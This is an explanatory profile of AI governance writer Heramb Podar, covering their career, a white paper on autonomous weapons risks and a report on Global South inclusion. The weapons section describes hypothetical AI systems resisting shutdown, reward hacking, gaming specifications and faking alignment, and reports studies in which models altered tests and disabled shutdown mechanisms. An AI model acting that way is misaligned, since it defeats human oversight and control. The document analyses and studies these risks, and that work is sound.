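# Heramb Podar: career and views on AI governance

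## Who is Heramb Podar, and how did they come to AI governance?

Heramb Podar is an Indian writer on AI governance, the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. They studied at IIT Roorkee, worked with the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US-based non-profit, and represented India in the youth organisation Encode. Their publications include a co-written paper on the technical risks of autonomous weapons and a report on the Global South's place in AI governance. They also comment on policy questions in online forums.

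AI governance includes both binding laws and non-binding documents. The European Union's AI Act is a law, with fines for companies that break it. The OECD AI Principles, adopted in 2019 by a group of mostly rich countries, are not binding, although governments borrow their wording. Governments also produce many less visible national strategies, draft policies and guidance documents, in which a ministry sets out what it wants from AI, sometimes years before parliament passes any law. Ministries often publish these drafts for comment, and much of the policy work Podar has described consists of writing to governments at about this stage.

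Almost everything public about Podar's career comes from short biographies of the kind contributors usually supply themselves. Such biographies rarely give dates, so the year attached to a role is usually the year an organisation published the biography, and the role may have started well before.

### Study and early work

The earliest material is in Erevna's *Heramb Podar*, an undated biography on a Harvard-hosted site. It describes Podar as a final-year student at IIT Roorkee, one of the Indian Institutes of Technology, which are public universities with a famously hard entrance exam. Podar's stated focus was foundation models, particularly ones "aligned with human values". Foundation models are large AI models that developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Alignment is the research problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend.

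According to the same short biography, Podar had previously interned at the Millennium Project, a think tank for futures research, apparently working on AI standards, though the wording is unclear. They also helped to lead non-profit organisations credited with helping more than 65,000 people across India during the COVID-19 pandemic, and wrote a book on cryptocurrency policy in India. The pandemic figure is hard to interpret because the biography doesn't name the organisations or define the help, which could mean anything from a month of groceries to a phone number for an oxygen supplier. The biography doesn't give the book's title either, but the book suggests that Podar was already thinking about how a government should handle new technologies, and not only AI.

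Above the text stands one more role, co-executive director of Policy for the People, with no account of what that organisation does.

CAIDP's *Spring 2024 Research Group* has the same text, word for word, so the internship, the pandemic work and the book all came before the middle of 2024. The CAIDP version doesn't mention the Policy for the People title, which could be older or newer.

It is unclear what degree Podar was studying for, and none of the biographies names the subject. They were a senior in spring 2024, and a year later CAIDP still listed them as a final-year student. In January 2026, their profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good, still gave IIT Roorkee as an affiliation and said they were pursuing a graduate degree. Either a five-year course ending in a master's or an outdated profile could explain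 these descriptions.

### The Center for AI and Digital Policy

Podar's longest documented connection is with CAIDP, which assesses national AI policies, trains people to work on them, and sends advice to governments and international bodies. It is incorporated in Washington and gained tax-exempt status in December 2021. Its staff list has fourteen names and does not include Podar. Its best-known product is *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, a yearly index that compares countries.

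Much of the labour comes from the AI Policy Clinic, a training scheme that runs each semester. Newcomers join a research group, where they study and write about AI policy and can contribute to the country sections of the index. Teaching fellows manage the clinic, and team leaders coordinate the research group's teams. According to CAIDP, more than 162 people from 61 countries took part in autumn 2023, including 96 from Africa and Asia, and 18 graduates of the scheme returned as team leaders. Participants can later join the Policy Group, which writes to governments. Some participants move up through these roles. For example, an Indian lawyer who graduated from the research group in spring 2024 is listed as a team leader in CAIDP's *fALL 2024 Research Group* and had joined the Policy Group by the following spring.

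Podar's path looks similar. In spring 2024 they were one of about thirty team leaders, a student among practising lawyers, data-protection officials and university lecturers. Team leaders are commonly graduates of the clinic, so Podar had probably taken it by the end of 2023, though no source gives a date. By spring 2025 they had joined the Policy Group.

The evidence for that second step is CAIDP's *Summer 2o25 Legal Group*, which also covers the spring 2025 Policy Group. It lists Podar under the Global Majority Team, with the name misprinted as "Herman Podar" in the heading but spelled correctly in the text. Global Majority means the countries of Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and much of Asia, and overlaps heavily with Global South. By then Podar was a policy research group lead, someone who "tracks and writes statements".

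In the year between the two biographies, Podar's stated focus changed from the technical goal of aligning models with human values to the governance and safety of foundation models, "particularly in a global south context". The new biography omits the pandemic work, the cryptocurrency book and the Millennium Project. It adds a stint mentoring young people at the Clinton Global Initiative and a summer AI governance fellowship at ERA, a research programme in Cambridge, where Podar worked on the risks of open-source AI. (Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, users can strip out its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it.) The fellowship was probably in summer 2024, since it is absent from the spring 2024 biography and present a year later.

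Podar's later roles are less clear. CAIDP's *FALL 2025 Research Group* does not list Podar in the Policy Group, and it names other people as leaders of the Global Majority Team. Yet their forum profile of January 2026 still described them as an AI policy research fellow at CAIDP. Both could be accurate, because CAIDP's board gives some alumni the title of research fellow, and a person might keep it after leaving a semester's team. But CAIDP's semester lists never give Podar that title, and the profile may have been out of date. There is no known role that began in 2026.

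### Statements to governments

Podar made the most specific claim about their policy work in July 2025, when they wrote that over the previous six to eight months they had been involved in drafting recommendations and official statements addressed to Chile, Lesotho, Malaysia, Israel, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and others. The African Commission oversees the African Union's human rights charter. Podar grouped all of these under the Global Majority, though not everyone would apply that label to Israel.

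Such statements usually enter the process through a public consultation, in which a ministry or agency publishes a draft and accepts written comments from anybody until a deadline. CAIDP's *Public VOICE* encourages people to take part, lists deadlines, gives general advice for commenters and adds recommendations of its own. It also says that an agency need not agree with a commenter but should give a "reasoned response" for what it decides. This matters for judging Podar's record, because a submission is good evidence of what its drafters wanted but not that the government changed its draft.

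Lesotho is the item on Podar's list that can best be checked. On 20 March 2025, CAIDP published a statement to the government of Lesotho on the second draft of the country's AI policy and implementation plan. The date falls within the period Podar described, and they were then on the team whose region includes Lesotho. CAIDP's list of these statements does not name individuals, and a coordinator reviews the Policy Group's submissions to countries, so Podar's share in the text is unknown.

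The evidence on the African Commission is less clear. The only statement to it in CAIDP's list dates from April 2021 and concerns the Commission's Resolution 473. A newer statement could have responded to the Commission's call for comments on its draft study of AI, robotics and human rights, which Biometric Update's *comments wanted on study detailing rights impact of ai adoption in africa* describes. The deadline of 8 May 2025 also fell within the months when Podar was drafting. Whether CAIDP or Podar responded is not established.

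No matching CAIDP statement has come to light for Chile, Malaysia or Israel. This is weak evidence against Podar's account, because organisations don't always post the comments they file, and the account doesn't require every draft to have gone out under CAIDP's name. The account is plausible, and a matching document exists for one of the five recipients it names.

In the same weeks, CAIDP issued two other statements on subjects close to Podar's interests. It sent one on AI governance to India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology on 28 February 2025, and another to the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain on 19 March. Only their subjects and dates suggest that Podar contributed to either.

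Lesotho has moved from its policy to a national strategy, which is meant to turn the policy's aims into a more detailed roadmap, according to CADE's *Lesotho moves from AI policy to national strategy and digital infrastructure planning*. No source connects any part of either document with CAIDP's comments.

### Encode and its India chapter

Encode is a youth-led organisation with national chapters that campaigns on AI policy. It was called Encode Justice until about the start of 2025. The evidence linking Podar to it is one firmly dated document, which Encode posted on 15 October 2024. That document, Colijn and Podar (2024) in *Policy Brief*, sets out the technical risks of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Alycia Colijn signed it for Encode Justice Netherlands and Podar for Encode Justice India.

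The byline shows that members in two countries wrote the text jointly and the parent organisation published it, which is one way the chapters can work. It does not show how large the India chapter was, what office Podar held in it, when they joined, or whether the role outlasted the change of name.

Encode and CAIDP differ more in style than in aims. CAIDP trains mid-career professionals and frames its work around international instruments. Its stated goals include monitoring how countries carry out the OECD principles and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and supporting the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Encode speaks for young people and chooses its subjects more freely. In January 2025 it posted pieces on a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission about the companion app Replika and on competition with China over technical standards. Encode's founder,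 Sneha Revanur, also sits on CAIDP's board.

### Effective altruism and existential risk

Podar also writes among effective altruists, who came to AI differently. They compare causes by asking how many beings a problem affects, how badly, and how much good one more person or dollar could do. This reasoning leads many of them to focus on existential risk, or x-risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. On this view, if a catastrophe would prevent all future generations from existing, even a small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. They worry about AI because systems far more capable than people might escape human control or help somebody build a weapon that kills on a vast scale.

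CAIDP approaches AI through human rights. It has campaigned for a ban on facial surveillance, ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention and a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights. The typical harm in this work is one that a specific person could take to court, such as a wrongful match by a police camera or a benefit refused by an automated system. A rights advocate will therefore ask for bans on particular uses and for meaningful human intervention in automated decisions, while someone worried about extinction is more likely to ask for tests of the most capable models before release, or for a halt to building them.

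Civil society work on AI overlaps somewhat with concern about existential risks (x-risks). CAIDP's board includes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned for years about losing control of advanced AI, and its public statements include a youth open letter on AI risks from April 2023. Still, Podar remarked in a forum comment that only a very small minority in civil society seemed concerned about x-risks.

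On their forum profile, Podar offered to help others with effective altruism "in Global South Contexts", getting started in AI governance, and AI policy outside the United States and the EU. In return, they asked for simplified technical conversations "for policy people". Their presence on the site was modest, with 44 comments and 192 karma, the forum's tally of readers' votes.

As far as is known, Podar has not published an account of how they entered the field. The order of the biographies suggests that they were a student interested in technology policy, found a training scheme open to people from anywhere, and then specialised in the countries that few others in AI policy were writing to. This is a reconstruction, and Podar might tell it differently. The closest they have come to an account is some career advice on the forum, where they told a questioner to work on whatever excited them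 and suggested looking for local or regional issues. They thought too many people aim for impact early in their careers, when hardly anyone will read what they write. Podar had instead spent about nine months "optimizing for fun" and said it kept them going.

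## Why does Podar think autonomous weapons cannot be reliably controlled?

Podar thinks that a weapon that picks its own targets has to sort people into categories, and that the sorting software can fail in ways no test before deployment will reveal. Podar and Alycia Colijn made this argument in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a twelve-page white paper from October 2024 that appeared as a preprint in February 2025. The paper responded to a draft that diplomats in Geneva were discussing at the time.

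### The talks in Geneva

The discussions take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty framework whose five protocols restrict weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In 2016 its member states asked a Group of Governmental Experts to consider lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal, and Bhatt and Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, note that critics often blame this rule for its slow progress. In 2019 the group did agree on eleven guiding principles, one of which confirms that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to autonomous weapons. IHL requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions.

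In 2023, states gave the group its present task of formulating "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The elements could therefore end up in a treaty or in something much weaker. From 2024, the Dutch chair presented them as a "rolling text", a draft that changes from session to session. The chair called it a "best guess" in the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Colijn and Podar responded to the September 2024 version.

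### From precise targeting to the classifier

Supporters of LAWS hope that these weapons will aim better than people do and so kill fewer civilians and soldiers. Colijn and Podar start from this hope and argue that such precision requires machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data. They list three kinds: supervised learning from labelled examples, unsupervised learning that looks for patterns without labels, and reinforcement learning from feedback on the system's actions. They say all three "rely on some sort of pattern or classification", so a weapon can achieve this precision only if someone first turns potential targets, including people, into categories. They conclude that regulators should control the classification algorithm rather than the weapon's outcomes.

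The claim about machine learning is too strong. A model can estimate a vehicle's speed without putting anything into a category, and reinforcement learning usually trains a system to choose actions. The phrase "some sort of pattern" is loose enough to fit nearly any method, but using a pattern in that sense doesn't imply anything about classifying people. Colijn and Podar don't really need the claim, though, because any weapon that selects targets must separate them from everything else, whatever its software. Human soldiers must do the same sorting under IHL, so Colijn and Podar need to show that the machine's sorting fails in ways that testing misses.

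Developers commonly split their data at random, train a classifier on one part and test it on the other. (Colijn and Podar call this cross-validation, which strictly means repeating the split several times.) A high score suggests that the classifier will do well on similar data, but data from a war may not be similar. Armies change their uniforms, the surroundings change as the fighting goes on, and the legal definition of a combatant can shift. The classifier then loses accuracy unless someone retrains it, which Colijn and Podar call degradation. This is the best-supported risk in the paper, because it is familiar from civilian machine learning and can affect a weapon with no unusual capabilities.

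### The nine assumptions

The paper's summary table pairs nine risks with an assumption that each one undermines. In shortened form:

| Risk | Assumption | Colijn and Podar's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box decisions | Testing makes behaviour predictable | Nobody understands or controls the inner workings |
| Immeasurability | Thorough tests capture every risk | Nobody can fully anticipate emergent behaviour |
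| Degradation | Rigorous testing before deployment is what matters | Accuracy falls over time |
| No grasp of human values | Programmed goals reflect ethics | AI lacks moral judgement |
| Reward hacking | Metrics capture the true goal | Systems game the metric |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The AI understands its goal | It misapplies the goal in complex settings |
| Stop button problem | Operators can always intervene | The AI resists shutdown |
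| Specification gaming | Rules and constraints prevent misuse | The AI exploits loopholes |
| Deceptive alignment | Testing shows that the AI follows human aims | It behaves well only under supervision |

Several of these are hard to tell apart. Reward hacking and specification gaming both mean satisfying the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose, and many researchers treat them as one problem. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the instruction is right. Suppose that every truck moving at night in the training data belonged to the enemy. A drone that learned "track the enemy" and one that learned "track trucks at night" would get identical scores, and the difference would appear only when an aid convoy drove past after dark. In deceptive alignment, a stranger possibility, a system with a different goal behaves well under observation because doing so lets it keep that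 goal.

The diplomats may not have held all nine assumptions. In their detailed discussion, Colijn and Podar tie only two of the risks, specification gaming and the stop button problem, to particular features of the rolling text. By March 2025 the draft also had a provision to limit the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation, as the edits proposed in India's *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025) show. Such limits don't depend on a trustworthy classifier, since a weapon that can operate for only twenty minutes over open sea will do limited damage even if its classifier is useless. Colijn and Podar don't discuss these limits, which are probably the best reply to their argument.

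### Fireworks and a recall order

Colijn and Podar illustrate reward hacking with a system meant to reduce the enemy's presence in a conflict zone. Its designers can't measure that presence directly, so they tell it to minimise the gunfire it detects. Fewer enemy fighters usually means less gunfire, but the system is rewarded only for reducing the sound. It begins to attack other sources of loud noise, including construction sites and celebratory fireworks, and these attacks count as success by the measure it was given. Colijn and Podar cite Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

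The story combines a metric that is a poor stand-in for the goal with a detector that mistakes drilling for gunfire, and destroying a building site lowers the count only because of the second fault. Better microphones would save the building site, but with the same metric the system could still improve its score by frightening everyone out of the district or breaking its own sensor. The story also depends on a weapon that has an open-ended objective and is free to find new ways of meeting it, unlike a missile that homes in on one kind of radar signal.

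In the second case, commanders send an autonomous unit to defend a critical area, then order it back when the situation calms down. The unit treats the order as contrary to its objective, "defend at all costs", and stays where it is, which could restart the fight.

This follows if the objective is the only thing the system weighs, because staying scores higher than leaving and the recall order becomes an obstacle. The obvious fix is to reward the system for obeying, but the right amount is hard to set. If the reward is worth less than the mission, the system still has reason to ignore the order, and if it is worth more, the system has reason to provoke a recall. Soares and colleagues worked on this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), a theoretical paper that Colijn and Podar cite.

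Whether the weapon could override the order depends largely on how the order reaches it. In the scenario, the order is a message for the system to interpret. A switch that cuts power to the firing circuit, with no software in between, would be much harder to override, because the system would have to stop the signal from arriving. A recall could also fail because the enemy jams the radio, which the paper does not mention. Bhatt and Bharadwaj list the ability to keep operating in "information-denied environments" among the military attractions of LAWS, and commanders may be unable to reach a weapon built for those conditions even if it does not resist them.

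### How much the argument can bear

Colijn and Podar use invented scenarios and report no experiment. They don't estimate how often the failures would occur or compare them with the mistakes of human soldiers. That comparison matters because supporters of LAWS claim only that the weapons would be more precise than people.

In several passages, Colijn and Podar also assume that a weapon keeps learning in the field. In one scenario, a "self-adapting" system gradually comes to attack bridges and power plants. A military could avoid this by freezing the model before deployment, but a frozen model degrades as the war changes. Retraining would help with degradation but would require a new round of tests. Colijn and Podar could have centred their case on this trade-off, but they list the two risks separately, as if every weapon carried both in full.

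They are wrong about "grokking", which they describe as systems learning and adapting in unforeseen ways and connect with weapons that outgrow their programming. In machine learning, the word has a narrower meaning. A network first memorises its training examples but does badly on new ones, then, after much more training, rather suddenly begins to do well on those too. This improvement happens during training. At most, it shows that a test halfway through training can be a poor guide to the finished model.

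Since the paper came out, researchers have observed some of the behaviours that it described only as possibilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models had raised their scores on programming tasks by altering the tests or the scoring code. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research gave models simple problems and arranged for a shutdown before they could finish. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, in some cases even when explicitly told to allow it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

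These studies make reward hacking and the stop button problem considerably more credible than they were in 2024. Awareness of being tested is weaker evidence for deceptive alignment, since a model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. All three studies concern language models, most of them working as agents on a computer, rather than weapons. A small image classifier on a drone doesn't plan or represent the possibility of being switched off. The findings would apply best to a weapon that uses a general-purpose model to make its decisions.

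Colijn and Podar's argument doesn't fully support their conclusion. They end by calling for a global consensus and "adaptive oversight mechanisms", but don't describe what an inspector would check or what would count as a pass. If tests can't capture how a classifier will behave, a regulator who inspects the classifier will have the same problem. Taken at full strength, their reasoning supports keeping the weapons out of use, at least for now. They also write little about algorithmic bias, the subject of a separate white paper that Encode posted on the same page.

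### The demand for a moratorium

That is the first demand in a statement on LAWS by CAIDP, which Podar posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2024. Podar's part in drafting it is not established. CAIDP asked for six things:

1. a moratorium, meaning a temporary ban on deploying LAWS until comprehensive regulations exist;
2. classification of lethal autonomous weapons, such as "loitering" AI missile systems, as weapons of mass destruction;
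3. a ban on AI systems that cannot comply with human rights and humanitarian law;
4. standardised reporting and independent oversight of military AI;
5. a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights;
6. civilian control, with no unverified AI systems influencing military decisions.

The moratorium fits the white paper well, because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance which systems will fail. The second demand is harder to defend. CAIDP bases it on "scalable lethality", the idea that a small group could launch thousands of weapons at once because each one wouldn't need its own operator. But one loitering missile, which circles an area until it finds a target, kills far fewer people than a nuclear or chemical weapon can, and some types have a human operator. The label would also be out of place in a forum on conventional weapons.

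### India's position

India's government wants nearly the opposite of what the white paper recommends. In its 2025 working paper for the expert group, *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the government asked states to regulate only "the use and effects of the system" and to leave the underlying technology alone. It regards technology as neutral, objects to stigmatising it for fear of misuse, and wants it to remain accessible for peaceful and developmental purposes. At the March 2025 session, the delegation added that IHL governs the conduct of war, and that new design-stage duties would go beyond it and hamper research.

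The legal part of this is open to dispute. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons during development, though India has not joined the protocol. Indian security interests probably matter as much. Bhatt and Bharadwaj cite long borders in rough and remote terrain, cross-border terrorism and patrols in the Indian Ocean.

India does support one prohibition, on using fully autonomous LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. But it considers a weapon fully autonomous only if no human is involved in identifying, selecting or engaging the target. If a person takes part in or supervises any of these steps, the weapon falls outside the rules, so some of the loitering missiles that worry CAIDP would presumably not be covered. India's list of good practices includes fail-safe mechanisms, automatic deactivation, testing and periodic technical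 reviews. Podar would presumably welcome much of this, but all of it is voluntary.

The sharpest disagreement is over human control. India preferred the phrase "human judgement". In September 2025 it told the group that the combined term "context appropriate human control and judgement" need not mean continuous human involvement, and that decisions made during design, programming and mission planning could satisfy it (India, 2025). Colijn and Podar argue that those early decisions introduce the bad metric and the missing exception, and that somebody has to be able to intervene afterwards.

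India has said it can support a politically binding instrument, a formal commitment without legal force. Bhatt and Bharadwaj make the best case for this, arguing that a treaty the main military powers refuse to join would mostly bind countries that weren't building the weapons. India voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on LAWS in 2023, partly, they suggest, because it preferred to keep the subject in the expert group. It voted for another in committee in November 2025, after the sponsors accommodated some of its concerns. India (2025) still abstained on a paragraph about human rights law, the framework behind much of CAIDP's statement.

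### The talks at the end of 2026

According to Automated Decision Research, support for negotiating on the basis of the rolling text grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. The UN secretary-general wanted a legally binding instrument by 2026, but ThePrint reported that the chair said in March that states would realistically miss that deadline. In September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described this as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

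The 128 parties to the CCW made the harder decision on 21 November 2026, after a week of meetings that ran past four in the morning. They settled on "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The conference president told AFP that some had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The president expected the work to separate weapons that IHL forbids from weapons that states may use under regulation. No source connects the white paper or the CAIDP statement with any of these decisions.

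Podar's report on the Global South also includes an objective on autonomous weapons and figures on where conflicts occur. The November agreement does not settle whether the new instrument will be legally binding. Until states finish the instrument, they can keep deploying lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under existing law.

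## Why does Podar want the Global South included in AI governance?

Podar thinks that AI rules will work badly, in rich countries as well as poor ones, if governments in the Global South have no part in writing them. Podar, Baffour and colleagues made this case to the governments of the Global North, roughly the world's rich countries, in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report they wrote for the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Podar announced it on 26 January, which left officials about two weeks to read it (Podar (2025), in *[Report] Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*).

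Eleven members of Encode wrote the report, with Podar as primary author. Eight of them signed it, one each from India, Ghana, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Bangladesh, Lebanon, Uzbekistan and Kenya. Podar appears under "Encode India", so Podar was still connected with the organisation after it changed its name.

### Toxic waste and tainted milk

Podar and colleagues give six reasons for inclusion:

1. Companies could exploit countries with weak rules.
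2. Weak rules in one country can harm people in others.
3. States that had no say in an agreement are less likely to respect it.
4. Southern policymakers know about risks that Northern ones may overlook.
5. Common standards benefit everyone, as they do in aviation.
6. Fairness requires a voice for the Global South, which they put at 88% of the world's population.

Most of these appeal to Northern self-interest, which makes sense given the readers.

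They illustrate the first reason with the toxic waste trade. In the 1980s and 1990s, firms in rich countries shipped hazardous waste to poorer ones with weaker environmental laws, and people there suffered the damage. Governments responded with the Basel Convention of 1989, which requires the receiving country's consent before a shipment leaves.

The comparison with the waste trade works best for harmful uses of AI. A company that can't sell a face recognition system to police in Europe might sell it in a country with no data protection law, and the people it misidentified would live there. The comparison works less well for building powerful models. Waste traders saved money by moving the waste, but the leading AI developers have little reason to leave the United States and China, where they have their staff, chips and investors. Moving wouldn't always free them from regulation either, since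 the EU AI Act covers systems sold in the EU wherever the developer is based. Officials can also turn waste away at a port, but they can't stop an online chatbot that way.

Events after 1989 support the argument better than the part of the history that Podar and colleagues tell. Many African governments thought the Basel Convention was too weak because it regulated the hazardous waste trade without banning it. In 1991 they adopted the Bamako Convention, which forbids imports of hazardous waste into Africa. The countries receiving the waste wanted stricter rules than the countries sending it did. If the same were true of AI, including the Global South would make the rules safer as well as fairer.

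The second reason rests on the Chinese milk scandal of 2008. Producers had added melamine, a toxic chemical rich in nitrogen, to diluted milk because the standard test for protein measured nitrogen. Podar and colleagues write that the products went around the world, harmed more than 300,000 children and led 24 countries to impose bans. Nearly all of the sick children lived in China, though this description suggests they were spread across many countries. The scandal mainly shows that weak rules hurt the people who live under them, since other governments found out and blocked the imports.

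AI could spread harm further than milk did. Anyone can copy a downloadable model across a border, and a fraudster can use it to reach victims in any country. But the milk came from the country with the weak rules, while the most capable models come mostly from the United States and China. Better rules in Ghana would affect how people there use those models, not how the developers build them.

Podar and colleagues support the third reason, legitimacy, with the example of the Global Compact for Migration, a non-binding UN agreement of 2018 from which several states withdrew. The states that voted against it included the United States, Hungary and Poland, so it is weak evidence about the effects of leaving out the South. The Kenyan example for the fourth reason is more useful. M-PESA, a service for sending money by mobile phone, lifted 194,000 households out of poverty, about 2% of the country's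 total, but it also exposed users to fraud and opaque prices, so Kenyan officials had to deal with these problems early. Podar and colleagues call the responses of Southern policymakers innovative but don't describe any, although Northern regulators could have used those details.

### Five objectives with deadlines

The report has five objectives, each with a timetable:

| Objective | First step | Last step |
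|---|---|---|
| AI safety institutes in the Global South | Feasibility study within six months | Initial groundwork by two years |
| A moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons | Technical workshop within four months | Technical report within one year |
| AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals | Working group within three months | Pilot tests of guidelines within one year |
| Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Task force within three months | Report on human rights impact assessments within 12 months |
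| Less language and cultural bias | Design of "stress tests" within three months | Results within one year |

If counted from the Paris summit, all of these deadlines except the two-year one had passed by February 2026. No source records a government adopting the timetable. It would have been hard to adopt because Podar and colleagues assign most of the work to "the Global North" or its safety institutes in general, without naming a lead government or a budget.

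AI safety institutes are state-backed bodies that test advanced AI systems and advise governments on their risks. Podar and colleagues want the existing institutes to train researchers from the Global South, adapt their safety protocols to local conditions and help in emergencies. In the announcement, Podar called the new institutes "(Regional)". Regional institutes could let small states share the cost, but the report doesn't develop this idea.

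The moratorium objective is much milder than its title. Podar and colleagues ask for workshops, research and a technical report that could support a later agreement, although Podar had posted CAIDP's outright demand for a moratorium two months earlier. They also want Northern experts to simulate the use of autonomous weapons in Southern conflicts, and Northern defence ministries to help deploy AI tools that would detect such weapons there. They compare these tools with the remote sensing used to monitor treaties on weapons of mass destruction. But a drone that picks its own targets can look the same as one with a human operator, so a satellite image wouldn't distinguish them. The plan also gives Southern governments almost nothing to do, even though the report is about including them.

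Podar and colleagues want development agencies such as USAID to audit AI systems for safety and ethics before using them in projects. They cite the Millennium Villages Project, which encouraged farmers in sub-Saharan Africa to plant maize that they then struggled to sell because the markets were too far away. An audit of the technology alone would miss a problem like that. USAID closed in July 2025.

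The human rights objective comes closest to Basel's consent rule. It would require Northern safety institutes to share their evaluations with Southern governments before an AI system went into use. A government can act on those evaluations only if it has people who understand them, which is a good argument for putting the institutes first.

The fifth objective is about systems that fail outside the conditions their developers had in mind. For example, a medical model might do well in Europe but miss diseases common in parts of Africa. Podar and colleagues propose that Northern regulators test their own rules against simulated Southern conditions, such as scarce resources, and that safety institutes evaluate systems meant for the Global South.

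They also suggest that some Southern governments missed earlier summits because the hosts didn't invite them, they lacked the staff and resources to contribute, or the agenda ignored their concerns. They don't establish which explanation applied to which country. The remedies are very different, since sending an invitation takes almost no effort and building up a ministry takes years. They propose consulting absent governments after each summit.

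Podar and colleagues leave out what governments in the Global South should do themselves, and promise to cover it in another report. No such report is known, and Podar's forum page did not list one in April 2026.

### Why write to smaller governments?

Podar returned to the subject on 2 July 2025 in *Why Engaging with Global Majority AI Policy Matters*, this time writing for people deciding where to work. Podar (2025) concedes that influencing the United States or the European Union may look like a better use of time. They had spent the previous months drafting statements to governments such as Lesotho's, and give four arguments for that choice.

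National rules can serve as a fallback when international ones weaken. Podar points out that the Trump administration had cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI, and that lobbying might dilute the EU AI Act. They add that in many Global Majority countries the state is the most powerful actor, so the danger often comes from a ministry or a police force. Their examples are Rwanda, where the organisers of the 1994 genocide used official ethnic categories to find victims, and apartheid South Africa. But if the state is the main threat, a policy it writes and enforces offers weak protection. Courts or auditors would need the power to overrule the state, and Podar notes elsewhere in the post that many of these countries lack independent auditing bodies.

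Few people are doing this work, and some of the consultations Podar contributed to drew fewer than ten public submissions. Governments often copied international texts with light changes, and one wrongly assumed that only European countries could join the Council of Europe's AI convention. Podar concludes that a single good submission can change how a ministry sees a risk. The treaty mistake is the best evidence for this, because an outsider could correct it in a paragraph. The low number of submissions is harder to interpret, because it could mean that each one gets more attention or that people expect the ministry to ignore them all. Podar doesn't give an example of a draft that changed.

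Middle powers could help build an international system. Podar names South Africa, Brazil and Indonesia as possible mediators between North and South and mentions their part in earlier diplomacy, including the Cartagena Protocol. That treaty, adopted in 2000, lets countries refuse imports of genetically modified organisms as a precaution. It shows that states without a large industry can win rules on a technology, though the United States, one of the biggest exporters, never joined.

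The Geneva Graduate Institute's *AI Governance at a Cross-Roads in ASEAN and BRICS* gives reason for caution about mediation. Its researchers did 20 interviews, five each in Brazil, India, Indonesia and Singapore, and found governments following their own national priorities rather than a common "Third Way". Brazil could mediate without leading a united bloc, but it would struggle to speak for countries that want different things.

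Risks also depend on local conditions. Models trained mostly on Western data may fail elsewhere, and rules such as the EU AI Act rely on institutions that some countries don't have. Podar's main example is autonomous weapons, which they expect rich countries to develop and Global Majority countries to suffer from. They say that over 80% of conflicts in the past decade took place in the Global South, and that the Global Majority includes more than 90% of the countries that ACLED, a conflict monitor, lists under its three worst levels.

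The first figure, 80% of conflicts, is slightly below the Global South's share of the world's people if that share is 88%, as Podar and colleagues wrote in January. Podar also doesn't say what counts as a conflict. The ACLED figure of 90% is better evidence because it would be well above developing countries' share of states. About two thirds of UN members belong to the G77, the main bloc of developing countries. Neither figure shows where armies will use autonomous weapons, and much of the recent development of AI-guided drones has happened in the war in Ukraine.

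### Can these countries influence the most capable models?

The main objection is that companies in a few countries build the most capable models, and other governments have little power over those companies. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, argue that the concentration of capital and models makes the Global South more dependent on a handful of countries and large firms. Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024), in *Voice and Access in AI*, found most of Africa, Latin America and South and Southeast Asia largely excluded from developing and governing advanced AI. A company could also withdraw its product from a small market rather than change it.

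Podar's arguments for including the Global South are much stronger for surveillance and welfare systems than for the existential risks that concern many readers of the forum where they posted. A ministry in Lesotho can decide whether the police buy face recognition, wherever the software comes from, but it can't make an American company test a model for dangerous abilities before training the next one.

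Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, reply to the objection on its own ground, the risk of a global catastrophe. They argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could matter in four ways:

- Developers might train highly capable AI on supercomputers or in data centres on their territory.
- People there might do the work of rating a model's answers, which companies use to train it.
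- Local developers might modify openly released models and make them more dangerous.
- Their governments might shape international rules, as Southern states did on climate change and on patents and public health.

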